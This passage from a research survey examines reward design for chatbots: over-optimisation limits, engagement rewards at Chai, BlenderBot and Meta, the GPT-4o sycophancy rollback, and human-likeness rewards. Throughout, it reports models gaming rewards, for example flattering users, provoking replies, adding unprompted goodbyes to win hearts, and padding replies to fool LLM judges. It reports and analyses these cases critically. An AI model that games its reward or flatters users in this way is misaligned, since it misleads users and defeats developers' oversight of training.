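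In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, although they warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping early helps if the developer knows when to stop. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. In the constructed example, a limit of 0.81 would therefore stop at five candidates, which is the peak, while a limit of 3.62 would allow a hundred.

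Recent work gives a better idea of where the limit should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons between replies. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. If $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it is much larger, the extra freedom brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 22 per cent.

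This law describes how well a proxy can recover the preferences of the judge that labelled the data, which was another model. It doesn't cover the gap between a judge's preferences and what people value. It also doesn't apply to a formula that counts question marks, because more comparison data wouldn't change the formula.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that limiting drift with a word-by-word KL penalty reduces reward hacking but also restricts what the model can learn.

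When a behaviour is good only in moderation, the natural remedy is a reward that levels off at a target. For example, a model's reward could rise with the share of its replies that contain a question, then stay flat once that share reaches two thirds. Levelling off can also weaken exploits. Suppose that in the constructed example every proxy score above 1 counts as 1, and the program picks at random among ties. A hundred candidates contain on average about sixteen ordinary replies that reach the cap and one exploit. The exploit no longer wins automatically, and expected quality is 0.25 instead of −1.63. Reinforcement learning may not select evenly among the tied replies, because a model could settle on whichever kind is easiest to produce.

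Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested this idea on everyday dialogue in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one reward for resembling the reply in a reference conversation and another for having the same intent, such as informing or asking. As each reward rose, the evaluation score, an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity, first improved and then fell. They called the turning point a *proxy point* and trained the model to reach it but not pass it. They report that this improved the evaluation score, but because that score was automatic, the experiment doesn't show that people preferred the results.

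Finding the target requires judgements from outside the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to do this for a learned reward model. The model is deliberately over-optimised several times, the results are compared with a gold model, and the most cautious turning point is kept. For conversation, this would mean repeated rounds of human ratings. A target for the number of questions also doesn't prevent nonsensical ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends combining bounded rewards with limits on drift, because neither is enough alone.

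Using several rewards at once helps when each correlates only loosely with quality. If two measures each correlate with quality at 0.3 and their errors are independent, their average correlates at about 0.41, and the average of four such measures at about 0.53. The gain shrinks if the errors overlap. For example, sentence similarity and word similarity will often be wrong about the same replies, so using both adds little information over using one.

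Averaging two scores protects against exploits much less than using the lower one. A reply that scores 6 on one measure and 0 on the other still averages 3, more than almost any ordinary reply. Using the lower score would give it 0, but then a single unreliable measure can also give a good reply a low score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the idea of multiple scores to learned reward models. Combining rewards also changes the point at which increasing each one stops being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best values for their two rewards together differed from the turning points they had found for each separately, so a developer can't tune each reward alone and then add them up.

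Rewarding several behaviors at once doesn't help either when those behaviors share a cause in people. Asking questions, paraphrasing and matching someone's style may all come from paying attention, so measuring all three would detect an attentive person better than measuring one. But a model rewarded for all three can learn to do them without paying attention.

Another approach is to require that helpfulness not fall, which limits the damage whatever its cause. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, in which training maximises one reward but requires other scores to stay above fixed minimums. *IR$^3$* (2026) instead sets a ceiling on features that the model has learned to exploit. The penalty for those features strengthens when the model exceeds the ceiling and weakens when it doesn't.

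Such a constraint depends on the accuracy of its helpfulness measure, which is another proxy. It also usually applies to an average. In the constructed example, choosing from sixteen candidates would keep average quality at or above the base model's, even though about one reply in seven would be an exploit. A separate limit on the share of very bad replies would catch this, if developers could recognise those replies.

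Penalising exploits one by one may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that they over-optimise too. Correcting for answer length, a well-known exploit, did not fix this and may have made it worse.

None of these remedies can make a behaviour useful if it accompanies good conversation without causing it. Researchers could check for this before any reward training by directly controlling the behaviour, as See and colleagues did, in a model that still writes sensible replies. A low rating would then be evidence against the behaviour rather than a result of broken language.

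## Rewards taken from users' reactions

A company with a popular chatbot can record what users do after each reply and reward the kinds of reply they respond to well. It doesn't need a theory of good conversation to do this. Jaques and colleagues tried this approach with about 45,000 exchanges. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has used it with millions.

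One argument for using these signals is the amount of data, and another is that it comes from users themselves. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, point out that paid annotators judge isolated replies in an artificial setting. Users react in the middle of conversations they chose to have, usually without being asked, and they supply more data as the product grows. In a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so their judgements may not match what ordinary users want.

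### Turning behaviour into labels

Training usually needs a label for each reply, such as 1 for good and 0 for bad. Developers get these labels from several kinds of behaviour, and each has other possible explanations:

| Signal | The reply counts as good if | Why that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | The user sends another message | She is still waiting for a usable answer |
| Length of the next message | It has, say, 20 words or more | She is complaining at length |
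| Retries | She doesn't ask for a different reply | She dislikes the reply but can't be bothered |
| Emoji reactions | She adds a heart | She is politely ending the chat |
| Star ratings | She gives three or four stars out of four | She gives everything four stars |
| Return visits | She comes back on a later day | She has nobody else to talk to |

Emoji reactions and star ratings are explicit feedback, while other signals, such as return visits, are implicit. Return visits are the hardest to use as a label, because a user who comes back after a month may have read hundreds of replies, and nobody can tell which of them brought her back. Companies therefore tend to train on a quicker signal and use return visits to evaluate the trained model.

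### Chai's pipeline

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai built rewards from users' reactions. They began by labelling old conversations automatically. Their main rule labels a reply 1 if the user then sent at least *K* more messages, and 0 otherwise. With *K* = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply session get a 1 and the last two get a 0.

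Chai's rule is almost the reverse of the conversation-length formula that Jaques and colleagues used, which gave most of the credit to the last replies before the user left. Chai's assumption seems more plausible, since a bad reply can drive someone away. But people also stop for unrelated reasons, such as their bus arriving, and the rule gives a dull reply the full reward if the user continues anyway.

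The researchers then trained a reward model, a version of GPT-2, on these labels. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would be labeled 1. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the eventual gain in session length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about 5.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the team had trained further on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland. It wrote four candidate replies for every turn, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-*n* sampling with *n* = 4). Using sixteen candidates lengthened sessions by a further 13.6 per cent, but the team stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. Adding an artificial delay of one second shortened sessions by 3 per cent, and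 a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6 per cent, so session length depends partly on things other than what the chatbot writes.

Finally, they ran a live test. They randomly assigned new users, at least 10,000 to a group, to the chatbot with or without a reward model and followed them for thirty days. *Day-30 retention* is the share of users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

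| What the reward model predicted | Session length | Retries | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The paper gives only relative changes in retention. If 10 per cent of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent gain would raise that to 13 per cent.

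The label that lengthened sessions most raised retention least, so a team that measured only session length would have chosen the worst reward model for retention. Predicting retries hardly lengthened sessions but raised retention about twice as much as that label did, a difference well outside the margins of error. (The difference between the second and third rows is within them.) The paper's abstract says that longer conversations translate into higher retention, but this table is evidence against that.

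Star ratings were less useful. About 84 per cent of them were four stars, the maximum, so most of the information was in the few lower ratings. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars had no clear effect on session length, while one that predicted whether it would get at least three lengthened sessions by 9.8 per cent.

The paper by Irvine and colleagues looks like an unfinished draft, since it prints the gain from setting *K* to 2 as "X%". Still, it found that choosing among four replies with a small reward model brought more people back, and this result is hard to dismiss because people were randomly assigned to large groups.

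The retention test does not show whether those people were better off, because it recorded what they did and not whether they were glad to have spent their time that way. Chai also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because a chat app profits from people who keep using it, and the paper describes retention as the metric that companies often want to optimise. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also mentions commercial reasons for wanting longer and more engaging conversations. The program it describes predicts where each candidate reply would lead over the next few turns and picks the one with the highest total reward. If the reward is engagement, such a program could choose a reply that keeps the user talking later over the best answer to the current message.

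### Which signals improve replies

Chai's figures don't show what the replies were like. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined the replies of BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They had 3.1 million of its messages, along with users' responses. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it, then had BlenderBot write 20 candidates and picked the one the classifier scored highest.

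Paid workers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary BlenderBot. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. An LLM judge checked the replies for particular kinds of behaviour, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Signal | Lead | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
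|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Next message is positive, 5 or more words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Next message is joyful, 5 or more words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that users were likely to answer made the replies more controversial but no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke the user into answering again. Choosing replies likely to get long answers from users gave the largest lead over the ordinary chatbot, but these replies were more often unfriendly. Choosing replies likely to get joyful answers was the best compromise, with a clear lead and half as many controversial replies as the ordinary chatbot.

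The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the researchers checked about 200 replies for each signal. With samples of that size, the drop in controversial replies under the joy signal is unlikely to be chance, but the increase under the "replies at all" signal is borderline, and the increases in unfriendliness could easily be chance. The explanation that the chatbot provokes people to keep them talking is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it.

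All the signals led to more information-seeking, such as questions. Part of this increase has nothing to do with users, because choosing the candidate reply to which BlenderBot gave the highest probability also raised the rate, to 43 per cent. But some of the questions looked like a way to keep the conversation going. When the researchers chose replies likely to get an answer of at least five words, the share that asked for off-topic information rose from 3 to 8 per cent.

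The researchers also tried to predict how many more turns a conversation would have, but couldn't train a classifier that worked. One reply probably contains too little information to predict how long a whole conversation will last. They acknowledge that the joy signal also has a drawback, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects too, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

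### Love reactions and goodbyes

Meta later trained on *love reactions*, the hearts users can add to its AI chatbot's messages by pressing and holding them. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, although users add the hearts on purpose. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with return visits. New users whose share of hearted messages was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the increase was 5 per cent. These are correlations, and cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

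The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a love reaction (a heart). Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of love reactions. None of those versions had been trained on the score, so this didn't test how well it would predict love reactions once a chatbot was trained to maximize it.

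They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and differed only in the weight on love. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
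| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain amounts to about 28 more hearts for every 100,000 messages. The same model's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, although the paper's introduction describes the gain as an improvement that maintained helpfulness and safety.

The models said "bye" more often because users tend to give love reactions as a conversation closes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a love reaction. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbots learned to say goodbye unprompted. One replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight on love reactions repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

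Both models trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Huang and colleagues used the term only for questions about something the partner had said, while Meta counted any question at the end of a reply, including "How can I help you further?" Losing some questions of that kind matters little. But in one example, the baseline ends its reply to an unhappy user by asking what is on her mind, and the trained model offers a list of resources instead.

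The extra farewells probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If another 2 per cent of messages contained "bye", and those messages were twice as likely as others to get a heart, love reactions would rise by about 2 per cent, not 28. Most of the increase probably came from the tone. The trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were about the same length as before. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

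The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct this bias. The model was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

Love rewards and length rewards can encourage opposite behaviour in a chatbot. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed, the chatbot wishes her good night, and she adds a heart and closes the app. Meta's method labels that reply 1 because it got a heart, and Chai's main rule labels it 0 because she stopped talking. Too much weight on love rewards could make a chatbot cut conversations short, and too much on length rewards could make it drag them out. Both labels come from real users' behaviour, but neither records whether she wanted to stop, and even conversations between two people rarely end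 when either of them wants.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

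OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give in ChatGPT. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' votes can favour agreeable replies. Meta found a similar trade-off, in which more weight on love reactions went with a lower helpfulness score.

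The votes are a likely cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they were the main one. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was only that each change may have contributed, and it gives no results for the same update without the votes.

It also describes the checks before release. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the model in a small live test. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive.

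That live test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which shared a weakness with the new reward. If people vote for flattery when training the model, they will also do so when evaluating it. The testers, who were right to be uneasy, provided the only evidence in the account that didn't come from users' immediate reactions.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't explain how to measure that. Return visits are the obvious measure, but people may come back for flattery too. Controlled studies of flattery and dependence can test that possibility better than a company's account of its own launch. In the second post, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over concerns about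 a model's behaviour even when the live tests look good, a remedy that depends less on finding the right measure.

### Learning from what users write next

A thumbs down shows that something was wrong with a reply, but users often show what was wrong in their next message, for example by asking for more detail, correcting a fact or rewording the request.

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 26.5 per cent of users' messages as further attempts at the same request with feedback, and only 1.25 per cent as praise. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent were such attempts.

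To use this feedback, the researchers had a model rewrite the reply the user was unhappy with. If someone asks for a summary of her thesis and then writes "shorter, please", the model writes a shorter summary, and training teaches it to prefer that version as the answer to her original request. The model also gets a description of the user's general preferences, drawn from her earlier conversations.

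Ten people compared the trained model's replies with those of the untrained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and preferred the trained model's 72.6 per cent of the time. But much of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback. On the researchers' own test, an LLM judge preferred the untrained model's replies over ChatGPT's original ones 32.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 46.3 per cent after training on replies rewritten without the feedback, and to 52.0 per cent after training on replies rewritten with it, so rewriting alone would account for about 14 of the 20 points gained.

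The method also depended on discarding much of the feedback. Using every rewrite raised the score on that test by about 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 after filtering. Part of the filter was a reward model, which removed any rewrite that it scored below the original reply, even though the rewrites were based on users' suggestions.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the rewriting. The model processes the request again, this time with the user's follow-up included, which changes its probabilities for each word. If the follow-up is "shorter, please", the words that begin a long digression should become less likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the follow-up towards those with it. The paper reports that training on WildChat this way improved results on standard benchmarks without making the model worse at other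 things.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Even finding the feedback was difficult. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, a smaller GPT-4o model detected only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise was a particularly poor guide because it was rare and went slightly more often to replies to toxic prompts. In one of the two collections studied, many users who praised the model were trying to get around its safety training and encouraging it to continue with a harmful task. A chatbot rewarded for praise would learn to comply with such users.

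Training on complaints had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, then trained another model, Vicuna, on those replies. Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when the new replies took the complaints into account, and 6.38 when they didn't. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, taking the complaints into account lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 Vicuna scored before this training. They suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

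Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is largely at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user's comment. A small model fixed 42.7 per cent of the errors without the comment and 77.9 per cent with it. For a larger model, the figures were 86.3 and 95.6 per cent. In real conversations, feedback raised the rate from 26 to 53 per cent for the small model and from 70 to 89 per cent for the large one.

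LLM judges often missed these improvements. In the real cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version just 54 per cent of the time for the small model and 34 per cent for the large model. LLM judges also produced the MT-Bench and WildBench scores, so those scores may understate the value of users' feedback.

The planted errors are better evidence than the real conversations. In the real conversations, a fix meant dealing with the user's complaint, and only one of the two versions had been written with the complaint in view, which gave it an advantage. Human annotators also agreed with the automatic check much less on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on the planted errors (0.81).

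Even accurate feedback may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9 per cent as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, her comment is useful for her next recipe but not for everybody's.

These studies also concern requests for help more than small talk. Jin and colleagues estimated that 84.5 per cent of WildChat users preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9 per cent preferred casual, friendly ones. Someone who asks for a summary will say if it is too long, but people seldom say that a remark in conversation was dull. They are more likely to change the subject, which the WildChat classification would count as a new request, not feedback.

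## Rewards for sounding human

Developers who learn too little from users' reactions can turn to recordings of people talking to each other. They then reward a reply for *human-likeness*, meaning that it resembles what a person would say or that someone believes it came from a person. This approach needs no list of good behaviours and no votes, but it assumes that people's replies are worth imitating and that users want a chatbot to talk as people do.

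### Real replies and random ones

Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards*, used about the simplest version of this reward. A program replaced one speaker in conversations from PersonaChat, which See and colleagues also used. At each turn, the program chose among three replies. It earned +1 for choosing the reply the person had really given and −1 for choosing either of the others, which came from random conversations.

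In one conversation, a speaker has just watched a horror movie. The other person's real reply, that they would rather read, earns +1. A reply taken from another conversation, "Do you have any hobbies?", earns −1, although many people might have asked that here.

People wrote the random replies too, so a program can't learn from this reward how human language differs from a machine's. At best it learns which replies fit a conversation. The program also only picks from replies people have already written, which rules out garbled sentences but prevents it from saying anything new.

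Even this was hard to learn. Going by the average scores, the programs picked the real reply about three quarters of the time in conversations they had trained on, but only about 41 per cent of the time in new ones, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They had apparently memorised which recorded sentences go together.

Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, did better by training 100 programs on different groups of conversations. The combined system picked the real reply from 20 candidates 32 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a single program. Fifteen people also rated conversations for fluency, engagingness and consistency, and the predicted reward correlated with their ratings at 0.90 or more.

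That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of the rated conversations were made up entirely of real replies and others entirely of random ones. Almost any measure of coherence could separate those two groups, and that would be enough for a high correlation. But a reward for a modern chatbot has to rank replies that all make sense.

### HAL: a score for what gives a machine away

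Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built a reward that compares people with machines. They started from transcripts of a *Turing test* run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Hasan and colleagues dropped games with very short conversations, which left 557. The human judges were right in 54.6 per cent of these, hardly better than guessing.

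To build a list of differences, the researchers first gave GPT-5 both conversations from each game and asked it to guess which partner was human and give three to five reasons. It guessed correctly 64.8 per cent of the time. Many of its 2,735 reasons repeated each other, so the researchers grouped similar ones and had a language model condense the groups into 32 traits, such as typing in lowercase.

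Next, GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, this time without comparing it with the other conversation from the same game. The researchers then fitted a *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which gives each trait a weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i A_i + b, \qquad p(\text{human}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the rating on trait $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. With all 32 traits, the formula correctly classified 77.47 per cent of conversations that had played no part in setting the weights. The traits themselves came from the same games, so this figure may be a little flattering. For the reward, the researchers kept only the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative, and accuracy hardly changed, at 77.12 per cent. These are some of them:

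| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase typing | 0.47 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 |
| Sometimes impatient, ends the chat quickly | 0.26 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Replies score high mostly by sounding like someone typing quickly on a phone. Raising the rating for brief, casual replies from 3 to 5 multiplies the odds of a "human" verdict by about 16. Asking better follow-up questions lowers the score, although Huang and colleagues had linked such questions to being liked.

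Each weight describes the effect of one trait when all the other ratings stay the same, and these traits overlap a lot. The negative weights therefore don't show that people in the transcripts asked fewer good questions or phrased things less naturally. Perhaps the machines in the Turing test also used slang and questions to seem human. But the reward uses the weights as they stand, so adding a follow-up question to a reply lowers its score if nothing else changes.

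The researchers also tried the score on doctor-patient conversations in which either an actor or a GPT-3.5 chatbot played the patient. A randomly chosen conversation with an actor outscored a randomly chosen one with the chatbot about 91 per cent of the time. But the actors' average score was −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16 per cent chance of being human. The score evidently ranks conversations better than it classifies them, and the training requires only the ranking.

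Eight language models played invented patients in 12,600 conversations, which GPT-5 then rated. The researchers paired conversations that had the same patient but clearly different scores. They trained models on these pairs using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring conversation in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The pairs included no human conversations, so the models learned to resemble the more human-like output of other models. Training raised the scores of all seven models tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

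In a test of whether people noticed the difference, 69 online workers played a doctor, talked to two chatbot patients side by side and said which seemed more human. This gave 326 usable comparisons. Counting ties and hesitant choices as partial wins, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8 per cent of its comparisons, the untrained version 53.6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 34.3 per cent.

The paper's table gives no margins of error. Its totals suggest that only about 108 comparisons were between the trained and untrained versions, and the table doesn't report their results separately. The 8-point gap is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. Participants judged only which patient seemed more human, not which was better to talk to. Seeming human is probably the right thing to judge for simulated patients that doctors practise on, one of the uses Hasan and colleagues have in mind.

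### Pleasing a judge or predicting the reply

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares two ways of training a small model to produce the next line of an everyday conversation. Both use the line a person actually wrote.

In the first, the model writes 16 candidate lines. An LLM judge scores each one for how close it is in meaning to the real line and how much of the real line's information it includes. Training then favours the candidates with higher scores. The second, *likelihood training*, raises the probability the model gives to the real line instead of rewarding anything the model writes. Language models first learn to predict text in the same way.

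The researchers tried each method with and without letting the model reason before it replied. They measured the average log-probability of real replies in new conversations (closer to zero is better). Two annotators also compared the model's reply with the real one in 100 conversations, so a perfect imitation would win about half the time.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
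|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's score kept rising during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. But the judge-trained models became worse than the untrained model at predicting people's replies, and their own replies never beat a real one. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, the untrained model typically gave each token of a real reply a probability of about 3 per cent. Likelihood training raised this to 18 per cent, while training on the judge's score with reasoning cut it to about 0.004 per cent.

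According to the paper's abstract, the annotators chose the more human-like reply, but their instructions were to choose the more natural and appropriate one. The difference hardly matters here because the judge-trained replies failed completely.

Gandhi and colleagues found that the models exploited the reward by writing very long replies, needlessly confirming details, asking unnecessary clarifying questions and repeating recent lines word for word. Some put several possible replies in parentheses, presumably because one of them might match the real reply. Long replies probably scored well because they were more likely to include whatever the real one mentioned. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and tried a reward based on length, but other exploits appeared.

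Likelihood training removes the incentive for such tricks. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so a model that gives more probability to a rambling reply has less left for the replies people gave. This lowers its score, even if a judge would have liked the rambling reply.

Reasoning makes likelihood harder to compute, because many trains of thought could lead to the same reply and the model can't add them all up. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximised a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

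$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the real reply and $z$ is a train of thought. Suppose a model is equally likely to produce either of two trains of thought, and the real reply has a probability of 0.5 after one and 0.02 after the other. The true log-probability of the reply is ln 0.26, or −1.35, and the right-hand side is −2.30. Training can raise the right-hand side by making the more helpful train of thought more common, or by making the real reply more likely after either one.

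In one example, a mother is talking to a sick child. The model with reasoning offers to call the doctor and stay at home, while the one without suggests that the child go to the doctor, apparently alone. But reasoning had an overall advantage of only 2.5 percentage points in the annotators' comparisons, which could easily be chance. Reasoning also seems to have helped the model find ways to exploit the judge's score.

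Gandhi and colleagues compared judges' ratings of 50 replies with human ratings before choosing what to reward. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.34 for a reply's intention and 0.35 for its style, so they left both out of the reward. Claude's correlations were above 0.5 for meaning and information, the two qualities they kept.

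Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-3B, the same small model they were training, as the judge. They chose it because its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. Claude's correlation with people was also about 0.5, so the small judge's correlation with people would be only about 0.25 if nothing else connects them. The exploits worked less well on Claude, so a stronger judge would probably have helped, but nobody trained the model against Claude to see whether it would develop new exploits.

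### A judge that ignores the conversation

A judge can also score how human a reply sounds without comparing it with one written by a person. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward for a companion chatbot, alongside a separate reward for empathy. A reply earned the human-likeness reward if the judge classified it as written by a person.

The researchers first prompted existing language models to act as the judge. The reward went up in training while the chatbot produced increasingly strange replies, so they kept those replies as test cases and trained two judges themselves. They gave one judge only the reply, and the other the conversation before it as well.

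| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Accuracy on earlier exploits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Trained, reads only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, reads the conversation too | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that is given only the reply looks better in this table, but in training, the chatbot learned to get high scores from it with natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues call this severe reward hacking, and they used the other judge instead.

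The test cases were misleading because they came from a chatbot that had learned to fool a different judge. A judge can detect all of that chatbot's tricks and still have a weakness of its own, which a chatbot trained with it tends to learn to exploit. One obvious weakness is scoring a reply without considering the conversation. "Haha same, I'm exhausted" sounds human on its own, but not as an answer to "What year were you born?"

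How well the replacement judge worked is less clear. The paper describes it as more robust but doesn't report how often the chatbot exploited either judge, and the replacement missed about two thirds of the known exploits. The chatbot's human-likeness score on CharacterEval, a public benchmark, rose from 2.85 to 3.08 when it learned to imitate example conversations, then to 3.12 with the reward training. Most of that gain therefore came from imitation, which fits the results of Gandhi and colleagues.

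### More human than the human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train models to play the user instead of the assistant, so that developers can test assistants without recruiting people. They argue that matching the one reply a user happened to give is the wrong goal, because the same person could have said many other things. Their LLM judge reads some of the user's earlier messages and then two replies, one real and one from the model. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real one is clearly the user's) to 7 (the model's is). The reward is

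$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The researchers capped the score at 5 because models in early runs learned to write replies that the judge rated much more human than the real ones. Such replies probably exploit the judge. The same reasoning arguably supports a cap of 4, the middle of the scale, where the judge can't tell the model's reply from the real one. A reply that scores 5 earns 0.67 and one that scores 4 earns 0.5, so the model still gains by seeming slightly more human than the user.

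Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply, with 600 judgements for each model and setting. These are the rates at which they picked the model's reply instead:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
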